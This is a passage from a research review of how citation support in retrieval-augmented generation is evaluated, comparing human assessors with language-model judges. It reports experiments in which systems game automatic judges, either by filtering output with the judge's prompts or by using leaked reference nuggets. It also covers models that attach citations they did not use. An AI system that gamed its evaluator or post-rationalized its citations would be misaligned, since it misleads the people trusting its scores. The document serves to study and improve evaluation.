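System 3 then scores 1. The organizers also use "soft recall", which is 1 if a system returns at least one abstract with the right label and 0 otherwise. System 1 scores 1 on soft recall for support even though it missed B. Gupta and colleagues chose this measure because the experts hadn't judged everything the systems returned.

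The experts judged a pool of only 244 abstracts, which covered 10 of the 40 questions and came from one run per team plus the organizers' baseline. This time they could also choose "partially supporting". If those questions had the usual number of sentences, the experts judged about five abstracts per sentence, out of up to 48 that the eight runs could have returned. The organizers favored abstracts that several runs had found, but included at least one from each run. If a later system searched in an unusual way, few of its abstracts would therefore be in the pool, as would have happened to the Sabir run of 2005 if it had been submitted a year later. The overview reports no removal test.

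So far, Task A has done more to show that judgments can be reused than to provide new ones for reuse. NIST's *2025 BioGen Track* (2026) lists the questions and the automatic scorer, but no expert judgments. The 2024 judgments have had more use. They supplied the known supporting abstracts for Task A, and TREC let teams use them to develop their systems.

### Searching for disagreement

Systems were much better at finding support than contradictions. In the expert evaluation, the two best runs had a precision of 68 percent for support when partial support counted. For contradictions, the organizers' baseline did best, with a precision of 8 percent and a soft recall of 10 percent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that systems struggle to find contradicting evidence.

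Systems probably are poor at finding contradicting abstracts, but the scores exaggerate the problem. Even a perfect system gets a soft recall of 0 on any sentence that no judged abstract contradicts. Many of the sentences may have no contradicting abstract, since an expert wrote them from the literature and some are uncontroversial, such as a description of what cannabidiol is. The automatic scores seem to have the same flaw. Two runs have a precision of 0.52 percent for contradictions, which is one sentence in 194, so the averages apparently include every sentence. The best automatic F1, which combines precision and recall, was 15.7 percent. We can't tell how far that is from the best possible score without knowing how many sentences have a contradicting abstract in the collection.

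There is also direct evidence that the search itself is hard. Sahoo and colleagues, whose abstract appears in TREC's *Proceedings 2025* (2025), had no labeled contradictions for the task, so they developed their system on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Searching by embeddings failed almost completely there because a claim and its negation get nearly the same embedding. Keyword search scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that the first result is always a contradiction. On TREC's sentences, the team came second for contradictions with an automatic F1 of only 8.6 percent. The two measures differ, but success on a small dataset with known contradictions is evidently a poor guide to success in searching all of PubMed, which may contain no contradiction of a given sentence.

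### What a fixed sentence leaves out

Task A measures how well a system finds sources for text it didn't write. It can't measure how often the system's own sentences lack support, because the system writes none, and the sentences it receives already have supporting abstracts. A system could therefore do very well on Task A even if it invents half of its claims when it answers questions.

A system that writes its own answer can game a citation test by making a sentence vaguer until the source supports it, as happened in the RAG track. Task A prevents this by giving systems fixed text, so they have to find evidence for the sentences as written.

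The two skills also overlap, at least for the University of Udine team. It used the same four search methods in both tasks, and its two keyword methods did better than its two embedding methods in both. In the automatic scores for Task A, the keyword methods reached an F1 of about 39 percent for support, and the embedding methods reached 20 and 11 percent. When the team used those methods to write answers with a small Llama model, the automatic support rates were about 77 percent with keyword search and 41 and 48 percent with embeddings.

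A system can find sources that support an answer without having used them to write it. The run with the best citation coverage in 2024 came from the ielab team, whose systems wrote the answer first and then had a language model match each sentence to retrieved documents. This matching step is much like the supporting half of Task A. It gave 92 percent of the sentences a supporting citation, whether or not the model had relied on the cited documents when it wrote those sentences.

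## Language models in place of human assessors

Each new run needs new support labels unless every system gets the same sentences, as in BioGen's Task A. At the 2024 RAG track's rate of about 150 labels per run, a developer who tried ten versions of a system would need about 1,500 labels. Few teams can pay people for that, so most use a language model. Researchers disagree about how far its labels can replace human ones.

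### The case for automatic judges

Farzi and colleagues estimate that a large evaluation campaign such as TREC costs tens of thousands of dollars. By contrast, the automatic judge for DRAGUN, the TREC track on news trustworthiness, compared 77,880 pairs of questions and graded 780 reports in about 13 hours on one graphics card, according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*. A fixed model with fixed instructions can also grade next year's systems by roughly the same standard, whereas new assessors might apply a different one.

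Supporters rely most on the finding that automatic labels barely change the ranking of systems. University of Waterloo researchers who help run the RAG track compared human relevance labels with UMBRELA's automatic ones on 77 search runs from 19 teams, and the resulting rankings correlated highly on three measures. They concluded that automatic judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". They later found similar agreement for support and nuggets, with taus mostly between 0.73 and 0.90. Human assessors also disagree about single labels, and search researchers have accepted this since the 1990s, so supporters see no reason to hold a model to a higher standard.

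However, the agreement depends on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which automatic labels gave similar rankings on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but not on simple precision and recall in the first ten results.

### When the judge is part of the system

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that there is "no fundamental difference" between a model that grades documents for a test and one that re-orders search results. Both estimate how relevant a document is. If a search engine sorts its results by the grading model's grades, its ranking will get a perfect score, and the test will only measure how well the search engine reproduces those grades.

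Citations have the same problem. Suppose a system writes ten sentences with one citation each. Human assessors would accept six as supported, for a score of 60 percent, and the automatic judge accepts those six and two more, for 80 percent. The developer then adds a final step that runs the judge's prompt and deletes the two sentences it rejects. The judge's score rises to 100 percent, while the human score rises to six out of eight, or 75 percent. The answer has improved, but the judge now overstates the answer's support by 25 points instead of 20. The judge also can't distinguish between systems that use this filter, since they all score 100 percent.

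Clarke and Dietz tested this on relevance by re-ordering the results of 2024 RAG track systems with UMBRELA's labels. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings fell from 0.89 for ordinary systems to 0.63 when systems contained parts of the judge. Among the top ten systems it was 0.38, which means the judge put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Human assessors also thought the re-ordered results were better, so developers have a legitimate reason to build judges into their systems. A study that validated a judge on older systems may therefore not apply to newer ones.

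Farzi and colleagues add two more concerns, drawing on *Principles and Guidelines for the Use of LLM Judges* by Dietz and colleagues (2025). A judge may give higher scores to text in its own style, which favors systems built on the same model. It may also have been trained on a test's topics and labels, and so could repeat those labels instead of making its own judgments.

Researchers have found it hard to isolate self-preference in answers with sources. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted small contradictions in the source passages and had models from different families write answers from them. Other models then judged the answers against the original passages without knowing which model had written them. People reviewed 88 cases, including 25 apparent false alarms, and found that none of the 25 was actually a false alarm. Some of the answers contained a different, real error, and in others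 the experiment's own label was wrong. The paper attributes the remaining differences in how often judges flagged answers to the models' writing styles and to mismatched labels. Simply comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for others can therefore suggest a bias that isn't there.

Some researchers want to divide the work between people and models. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Guglielmo Faggioli and others, describes several ways to do this, with different amounts of human involvement. Ian Soboroff of NIST took a firmer position in his 2025 article, *Don't use LLMs to make relevance judgments*. Yet he also co-authored the studies that found good agreement on nuggets and support, and Clarke helped build DRAGUN's automatic judge. The researchers disagree mostly about which conclusions automatic labels can support.

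### Testing the judges

Before Auto-Judge, researchers had mostly tested automatic judges on relevance labels for documents. *Judging the Judges* (2025), for example, released 42 sets of such labels from eight teams. Auto-Judge tests judges on whole answers with citations, and its design addresses several of the objections above.

Other TREC tracks, called host tracks, collect runs from their participants. The Auto-Judge organizers replace the names of teams and runs with codes and pass the runs to the teams that build judges. Each judge scores every run before the human assessments are public, so no model can have been trained on them. The organizers then compare each judge's ranking with the official one. Some leakage remains possible, since a model's training data may include topics that came from an old query log.

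The pilot used runs from the 2025 DRAGUN, RAG and RAGTIME tracks. The runs contain about 16,000 answers, though assessors covered only 16 to 30 topics per track. The organizers report Kendall's tau and a top-weighted version that penalizes mistakes in ranking the best systems more heavily. Their software can also measure agreement on single labels and on which of two answers is better.

Farzi and colleagues published results for some simple judges. One was a formula that used no language model. It scored answers on BM25 keyword matching (30 percent), the presence of query terms (30 percent), overlap between the answer and the query (20 percent), and a length between 50 and 500 words (20 percent). The others were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each with a short grading prompt.

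| Judge | DRAGUN, tau | DRAGUN, top-weighted | RAG nuggets, tau | RAGTIME coverage, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.531 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.395 | 0.336 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.432 | 0.362 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

On DRAGUN, the formula ordered more pairs of runs correctly than either language model, although it can't distinguish true sentences from false ones. It did worse on the top-weighted measure, so its advantage came from sorting the weaker runs. Farzi and colleagues suggest that DRAGUN's unusual task explains the result. Chance could also explain it. The formula's tau is 0.10 and 0.14 higher than the models', and with 28 runs, random scoring would produce taus with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

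The language models agreed best with the RAGTIME ranking, but that ranking came from Auto-ARGUE, the automatic scorer, rather than from people. Auto-ARGUE used Llama 3.3 with nuggets that people had written. The pilot's only test of citation support, in which two Llama models reached a tau of 0.465, has the same weakness. Llama 3.1 also used Auto-ARGUE's own prompt for checking citations, so the test can't show whether either model judges citations as people do.

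Farzi and colleagues think Llama did better than Qwen on RAGTIME because a Llama model had produced the reference scores. The evidence for that is weak, because when they added the citation check to predict RAGTIME's combined score for coverage and support, the version that graded relevance with Qwen reached 0.579, higher than the 0.532 with Llama.

In RAG4Reports, the ACL contest on the same RAGTIME reports, the reference ranking came from human annotations. Tran and colleagues developed several judges on the pilot data and entered them in the contest. One of them had GPT-4o mini write a checklist of five items and count how many a report satisfied. Its tau with Auto-ARGUE's nugget coverage was 0.67, but its tau with the human ranking was only 0.30, partly because the human ranking also depended on citation quality, which the checklist did not measure. Ranking the reports by length alone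 gave a tau of 0.22 with the human ranking. Auto-ARGUE, working from human nuggets, reached 0.64, the highest in the contest.

The 2026 round should provide better evidence. TREC Auto-Judge released runs from two host tracks in August and plans to score the judges against human assessments that become available after the TREC 2026 conference. No results were public by early December 2026.

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues say in their track proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge*, that they will name a best judge each year and encourage researchers to use it when they have no human assessments. This would make published results easier to compare, but it would also give every developer the same judge to optimize against. In the second year, they plan to include adversarial runs that try to fool the judges. By the fourth year, they want a method for predicting when earlier human judgments are safe to use and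 when people have to judge again.

### DRAGUN's judge and its human rubrics

DRAGUN's organizers built a much more accurate judge for their own track by giving it a good deal of human work. Participants receive a news article and write a report of up to 250 words that helps readers decide how far to trust it. For each of 30 articles, three assessors researched the publisher, the author and the main claims on the open web. One of them merged the results into a rubric of at most ten questions, with short answers and a weight of 4, 2 or 1 for each question. An answer earns 1 if the report covers it fully and 0.5 if it covers it partly:

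score = Σ (question's weight × average credit for its answers) / Σ (question's weight)

One rubric, for an article in *The Verge* about a lawsuit against Apple, includes the question of what *The Verge* is. The question has a weight of 4 and three answers, about the publication's ownership, its political leaning and its record with fact-checkers. A report that covers the ownership fully, the leaning partly and the record not at all has an average credit of 0.5, so it earns two of the four points.

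The judge is GPT-OSS 120B, which also judged support in the 2025 RAG track. It receives the article, the rubric and two reports that assessors have already graded, and then grades a new report. Its ranking of 26 runs had a tau of 0.872 with the human ranking, so about 6 in 100 pairs of runs changed order. With the two language models in the Auto-Judge pilot, 28 to 30 in 100 pairs changed order on nearly the same runs. The models differed too, but the human rubrics and graded examples probably account for much of the improvement.

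The judge agreed with assessors on 86.7 percent of single answers, but a program that always chose "none" would have agreed on 86.4 percent, because assessors found no trace of the answer in that share of cases. The judge's kappa of 0.50 is more informative and indicates moderate agreement. On DRAGUN's other task, in which systems propose questions a reader should ask, tau was 0.678.

The rubrics are better suited to reuse than nuggets drawn from a pool, because they don't favor facts that the participants happened to find. Assessors wrote the rubrics before seeing any runs and could use the whole web. Some of the answers may be missing from the collection that systems must search, but that affects every system.

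This judge doesn't test attribution, though. Like the 2024 nugget score, it ignores the citations, and the paper leaves checking them to future work.

### What systems gain from knowing the test

*Insider Knowledge* measures how much a system can raise its scores if its developers know how the automatic judge works. It uses Crucible, which writes reports in much the same way as Auto-ARGUE scores them. Crucible's language model reads the retrieved documents and writes nuggets, which are questions with answers. It then searches the documents for a passage that answers each nugget and condenses the passage into one sentence with one citation. The short version of the report consists of the best sentence for each nugget.

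Dietz and colleagues ran Crucible on 19 report requests from the 2024 NeuCLIR pilot, for which people had written all the nuggets. Auto-ARGUE scored the reports using Llama 3.3. The researchers then gave Crucible two kinds of secret information about the evaluation. Some versions used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would fail its checks. Others replaced Crucible's nuggets with the human ones from the test, as if the system had predicted them all.

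| What Crucible knew | Change in automatic scores |
|---|---|
| The prompt that checks citations | Citation support up 18 to 20 percent |
| The human nuggets | Nugget recall up 44 to 59 percent |
| The prompts and the nuggets | All four measures at 0.97 to 0.99 |

A bug had left part of Crucible's prompt out of these runs. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results with the full prompt, which show a larger effect on citations. Filtering with the judge's own prompts raised Crucible's citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.562. The best system from the 2024 pilot scored 0.835 on citation support, so filtering moved Crucible from below that system to above it.

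Part of the improvement may be real. The researchers compared two reports on the same topic, one written using both secrets and one using neither, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One researcher trusted the citations more in the report written with the secrets, because the cited passages more clearly named the people and companies involved. But this is very little evidence, since they compared only one pair of reports and knew the experiment.

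In the team's TREC 2025 entries to RAGTIME, filtering raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered methods scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where NIST's assessors judged the citations, the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. *Insider Knowledge* treats this contrast as proof that the filter exploits the judge's prompt. The evidence is weaker than that, because the tracks had different topics, documents and scoring rules, and Auto-ARGUE gave nearly every RAGTIME run a higher support score than people did. Still, the automatic scores were clearly too close together to distinguish the team's methods, whereas the human scores varied enough to do so.

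Guessing all the human nuggets is an extreme case. When Li and colleagues compared ten human questions about a meteorite with automatic ones, they found only two clear matches. Systems could come much closer if a language model writes the test's nuggets, because a similar model can write similar nuggets for the system even if the test's nuggets never leak. The same team may even build both the report writer and the judge. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang describe entering one nugget-based program to judge reports in the ACL contest and another to write them.

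Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping prompts and nuggets secret and running systems on a platform that returns only scores. That conflicts with the usual way of reusing a test collection, in which anyone can download the judgments. DRAGUN's organizers, for instance, have published their rubrics, human labels and judge. This lets other researchers check the results, but a developer could also write reports from the rubrics. A high score from a later system will therefore mean less unless its developers can show that they didn't use the rubrics.

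### A scorer that failed its check

An automatic judge can also give the wrong result for an ordinary technical reason. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) compared two ways of answering 13 questions from 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers, while the other had a language model rewrite them as linked wiki pages, which it then browsed. Cochran registered the main hypotheses in advance and added a citation analysis later. For that analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each one.

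The scorer first found support for 40.2 percent of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9 percent of the retrieval system's. Two people then labeled 100 of the claims. Cochran had decided beforehand to trust the scorer only if its labels matched theirs on at least 70 percent of the claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40. The two people agreed with each other on 94 claims, but the scorer's labels matched one person's on only 54 and the other's on only 50.

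The check led Cochran to a bug in the program, which had cut off cited passages after 1,500 characters. This affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's, whose passages were shorter. With the full passages, the order reversed, and the retrieval system scored 53.8 percent to the wiki's 41.5 percent. According to the human labels, the true figures were much higher and the difference between the systems was uncertain. Both people found support for 78 percent of the retrieval system's claims, while for the wiki's claims one found 78 percent supported and the other 86 percent.

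Even after the correction, the scorer agreed with the two people on only 69 and 65 of the 100 claims, which left it one claim short of the 70 percent requirement with one of them. But the people had found support for 78 and 82 of the claims, so a scorer that marked every claim as supported would have agreed with them more often. That scorer would have failed the kappa requirement, which is why a check needs both percent agreement and kappa.

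Running the scorer again would not have exposed the bug, because only 10 to 14 percent of its verdicts changed between runs. Adding a second model may not help either. Cochran had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate whole answers on several criteria. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.81 for how well an answer connected different papers, but 0.04 for how well the sources supported it. These figures are rough because they come from 26 answers, but the models evidently agreed more on the narrower question.

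The errors also ran in the opposite direction from those in the RAG track, since GPT-5.4 was stricter than people here.

### How many human labels each use needs

The evidence supports using a language model to separate good systems from bad ones within one evaluation, to check answers against a human-written list, and to find likely bad citations for a person to review. It doesn't support using a model alone to choose between systems with similar scores, to rank systems that contain the judging model, or to state how often citations support an answer.

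None of these studies specifies how many human labels each use requires, but standard sampling formulas give a rough estimate. The table assumes 95 percent confidence and, for comparisons, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Purpose | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Confirm a difference of 20 points in support (70 and 50 percent) | About 90 per system |
| Confirm a difference of 10 points (70 and 60 percent) | About 350 per system |
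| Confirm a difference of 5 points (70 and 65 percent) | About 1,400 per system |
| Estimate a system's support score to within 5 points | About 290 |
| Find what share of bad citations a judge catches, to within 10 points | About 100 bad citations |

The last row can require many more labels than it appears to. To find 100 bad citations, an evaluator has to label about 290 if 35 percent are bad, as in the 2024 RAG track, and 1,000 if only 10 percent are.

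A model can reduce the human work a little. It labels a very large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the evaluator uses the human labels to correct the model's average. The reduction depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. The 2024 labels from GPT-4o and NIST's assessors have a correlation of about 0.54, which would reduce the number of human labels needed from 290 to about 205. *The RAT* (2026) similarly found that large numbers of labels from GPT-4o mini, which accepted many failures as successes, could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

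These numbers hold only if the labels are independent. Citations from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together, so an evaluator should take one citation from each answer or label more citations. Measuring agreement by having two people judge every citation doubles the work.

The human labels also have to be for answers from the systems being tested. GPT-4o overstated precision far more for some of the 2024 RAG runs than for others, so a correction based on one system can be badly wrong for another. A developer who has used a judge to filter a system's answers needs new human labels for a sample of the filtered answers, because the remaining mistakes are the ones the judge missed.

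## Citations that pass the support check and still mislead

Even perfect support labels would not show whether the system based a sentence on the cited page or wrote it from memory and attached a matching page afterward. The usual labels also have no clear category for a sentence that overstates its source, such as one that states a fact where the page reports a possibility, or a cause where the page reports a correlation.

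### Same answer, different origin

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that agrees.

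As in the Eiffel Tower example, both kinds of citation can look identical on the page, so an assessor has to give them the same label. More grades or more expert assessors wouldn't help.

Sometimes a system's design is enough to show that its citations can't identify which documents were used to write the answer, as with the BioGen team that matched documents to finished sentences. When a model writes the answer and the citations together, finding out whether it used the documents it cites requires experiments on the model.

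### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues experimented on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again.

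For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited two passages. When the researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

The table covers only the answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63 to 70 percent of the total.

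| Passage that received the phrase | Answers repeating the phrase | Answers citing the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one of three conditions, Wallat and colleagues found that the model cited 57 percent of the phrases they had planted. They conclude that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't measure that share. The model may well have used the sources it originally cited, and in the *Rocky* example it kept citing them.

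The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), adds a check on whether the altered passages could have supplied the answer. The model reproduced the phrase in 14 to 21 percent of cases when it received only the altered passage, and in 30 to about 40 percent when it received the passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages probably didn't contain the claim, then. But the low rate for the original sources is surprising, and the researchers can't tell whether it comes from unstable answers or from original citations that were unfaithful.

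Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and required exactly one citation per sentence. This made the test harder, because a planted phrase had to replace the original citation rather than add another. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman series, the model cited that summary instead.

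On three datasets based on Wikipedia, the model cited the passage containing the planted words for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13 percent. On a fourth dataset, built from other web pages, it did so for only 2.9 percent. Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with what the model did when nothing had been planted. In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Because the model always gives the same output for the same input, the rate would be zero without the planted words, so the words must have caused the change.

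They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 percentage points more often on the web dataset. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents received fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. Still, the results give no sign that training a model to answer correctly also teaches it to cite the source it used.

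Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. They don't show that the answer came from memory, since the model might have taken Heath Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation, that the model was following its instructions to answer from the passages, one of which now contained the words.

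A careful assessor would also reject most of these citations, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify a role or a film. The experiments therefore directly produce unsupported citations, and the concern about whether models use the pages they cite is an inference from those results. If a model picks its citations by matching words, it will often pick a page that supports the sentence, and no support check will show how it chose the page.

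### Removing a source and looking inside the model

A more direct test is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. Naphade (2026) did this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* with disputed yes-or-no questions, each with about nine documents on different sides. For 200 of the questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the model's probability of answering "yes". The model named the right document for 26 percent of the questions, compared with about 11 percent expected from guessing.

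Removing a source can also fail to show that the model used it. If the visitor guide and an encyclopedia both give the tower's height, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. Changing the guide's figure to 424 meters is more informative. If the answer changes to 424, the model must have used the guide. If it stays at 324, the model may never have used the guide, or it may have used the original figure and fallen back on its training when the new figure conflicted with it. Wallat and colleagues leave this kind of test to future work because they think it requires a better understanding of the model's internal processes.

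Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied those processes in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. Each question came once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact in the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far the model moved toward opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence:

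score = (D_patched − D_unrelated) / (D_relevant − D_unrelated)

D is the model's preference for the bracket over the period. A score of 0 means the copied values had no effect, and 1 means they fully restored the citation.

No single component controlled whether the model cited the document. An early part of the process marked the word "Uganda" in the question as one that also appeared in the document, and copying the values at that word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. Amplifying the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers.

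Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow matching of names. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't distinguish it well from careful reading. The unrelated facts were chosen at random, so most would have been about other countries. A careful reader would also notice first whether the document mentions Uganda. A document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital would be a better test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say whether it came from the document. They studied only one small model, with one document at a time.

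Other work suggests that a model's memory and its sources are hard to separate. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models write reports on topics from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, and a larger Llama model judged whether the citations were correct. When a model wrote a citation, the layers that researchers usually associate with stored knowledge were more active if the citation was correct than if it was incorrect. One possible reason is that a model recognizes a good source partly because it agrees with what the model learned in training. If so, a sentence can depend on both memory and the source.

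Dassen and colleagues used four such signals to detect bad citations. For the larger of the two models, 33 percent of the citations their best detector flagged were incorrect, compared with 19 percent of all citations, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. They trained the detector on support labels, so it predicts which citations lack support rather than which sources the model used.

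*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution* (2024) describes a way to build citations from a model's internal signals. The method finds the parts of an answer that depend on the retrieved text and links each part to the documents that contributed to it. On open-ended questions, these citations were about as good as those that models write themselves. They attempt to record which documents the model used, but someone still has to check that the documents support the sentences.

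### When use matters

Someone who wants to verify a claim may reasonably not care how the system found the source. If the visitor guide gives the tower's height as 324 meters, the reader has a source for that claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a link to a supporting source corroborative and a link to the source that produced the text contributive. It argues that many applications need both.

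The objection is right about checking a single claim. If a competent person has confirmed that the source supports the claim, the claim has the source's authority whether or not the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues argue that the model's use of the source matters especially in law and medicine, where readers may have to trust an answer because its sources are credible, but it would matter to these readers mainly when nobody has checked the claim.

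Whether a system used the sources it cites matters more to people who need to predict what it will do next. If a company's chatbot cites the refund policy but answers from memory, its citations can all pass a support check today, but it may keep giving the old answer after the policy changes. Use also matters when sources disagree. A model that produces an answer first and then looks for a source to match may cite the one study that supports the answer and leave out three that don't, and an assessor who checks each citation separately will find nothing wrong.

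Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a system hasn't used a document, it should leave out the citation or name its own memory as the source. But under existing recall measures, a system scores higher if it finds a supporting page after writing the answer than if it cites no page.

Testing whether a system used its sources therefore requires a different experiment, in which evaluators control what the system reads. They might be able to reuse parts of the experiment by building a fixed collection in which some documents contain altered facts, then having a program check whether each new system's answers follow the alterations. This would work only for systems that can run on the collection, which rules out most audits of public answer engines. It would measure how much a system generally depends on its sources, but would not show where any particular sentence came from.

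### Claims that are stronger than their sources

Overstatement is a different problem because the evidence for it is in the sentence and the passage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built a test called ForceBench from pairs of claims about the same passage. One claim is as strong as the passage allows, and the other goes slightly further. The pairs cover five kinds of overstatement:

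| Kind | Passage | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is "associated with" up to a 40 percent risk of neurodevelopmental disorders | It "results in" that risk |
| Certainty | Men "may have been more susceptible" to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial tested a drug for prolonged seizures in children | The result holds for patients in general |
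| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It currently has nine |
| Number | One Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2 others | The number is 2 |

The researchers took passages from existing datasets of cited answers and drafted a careful claim and a stronger one for each. Two research assistants independently reviewed all 433 pairs. Using only the passage, they marked the words that determined whether each claim was supported, checked that the careful claim had support and the stronger one didn't, and corrected the wording. They rejected a pair if the stronger claim added a new fact or changed the subject. Their decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.78, and 283 pairs passed the final review. The researchers then removed surplus examples of some kinds and two faulty pairs, leaving 198 for the main test.

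That kappa is much higher than the 0.33 between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors on support, but the tasks differ. The assistants saw both claims side by side, along with a suggested answer, and the RAG track showed that people tend to go along with a label they have seen. An assessor in an ordinary evaluation sees one sentence and has to notice the overstatement without being prompted.

### How well judges notice overstatement

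Four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged each claim separately. A model failed on a pair if it scored the overstated claim at least as high as the careful one. When an ordinary prompt asked whether the passage supports the claim, the models failed on 374 of 792 pair judgments, or 47.2 percent. When the prompt asked whether the passage justifies the claim exactly as worded, they failed on 24.5 percent. Listing the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not change that rate. With a prompt that included irrelevant criteria, such as fluency, the models failed on 50.9 percent.

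Counting the words that a claim shares with the passage failed on 32.8 percent of the pairs, fewer than the models failed on with the ordinary prompt. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because ties count as failures and a judge with three possible scores will produce many more ties than a word count.

With the prompt that listed the five kinds, each claim scores either 1 or 0, so the average difference between the two claims equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in reverse order. The average difference was 0.754 and the share in the right order was 0.755, so about one pair in 792 was reversed. Apart from any unusable replies, which also counted as failures, the models must have tied the two claims in nearly all the other cases by accepting both or rejecting both. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between accepting both, which lets an overstatement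 through, and rejecting both, which penalizes a careful sentence, although an evaluator would want to know which mistake a judge makes.

ForceBench also can't show how common overstatement is, because the researchers chose passages suited to overstatement and wrote the overstated claims for the test.

### One sentence, three defensible labels

Suppose a system writes "Men were more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362" and cites the passage that says they may have been. Three assessors could reasonably disagree:

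| Label | Reasoning | Value in the RAG track | Value in RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The passage and the sentence agree about which sex was at greater risk | 1 | 1 |
| Partial | The passage supports the comparison, but not the certainty | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | The sentence makes a single claim, and the passage doesn't make it | 0 | 0 |

The RAG track's rule for partial support works when a passage gives the Eiffel Tower's height but not its completion date. It doesn't settle the plague example, because certainty isn't a separate part of the sentence, as a date is. The "according to" test is stricter here, since a careful reader wouldn't agree that, according to this source, men were more susceptible, though a hurried reader might.

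If the assessors choose partial support, the sentence gets a score of 0.5, the same as a sentence with an unsupported date. A developer looking at the average score couldn't tell whether the system leaves facts unsupported or exaggerates the ones it finds, and these two problems need different fixes.

Assessors could fix this with finer labels that record separately whether the passage covers every fact in the sentence and whether the sentence makes a stronger claim than the passage. The assistants who reviewed ForceBench's pairs already recorded the kind of overstatement, its severity on a three-point scale, and a corrected wording. The improvement from the stricter prompt also suggests that asking about strength directly helps, at least with language models. A trial is still needed in which at least two people independently apply such labels to sentences written by real systems. It would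 show whether people can agree on strength without seeing a weaker version of the claim, and how often systems overstate their sources.

A strength label would still compare the sentence only with the cited page. If a paper's abstract claims a cause from a correlation, a sentence that repeats the claim will pass. The label would also have to cover understatement, since a system could otherwise avoid every penalty by adding "may" to all its sentences.
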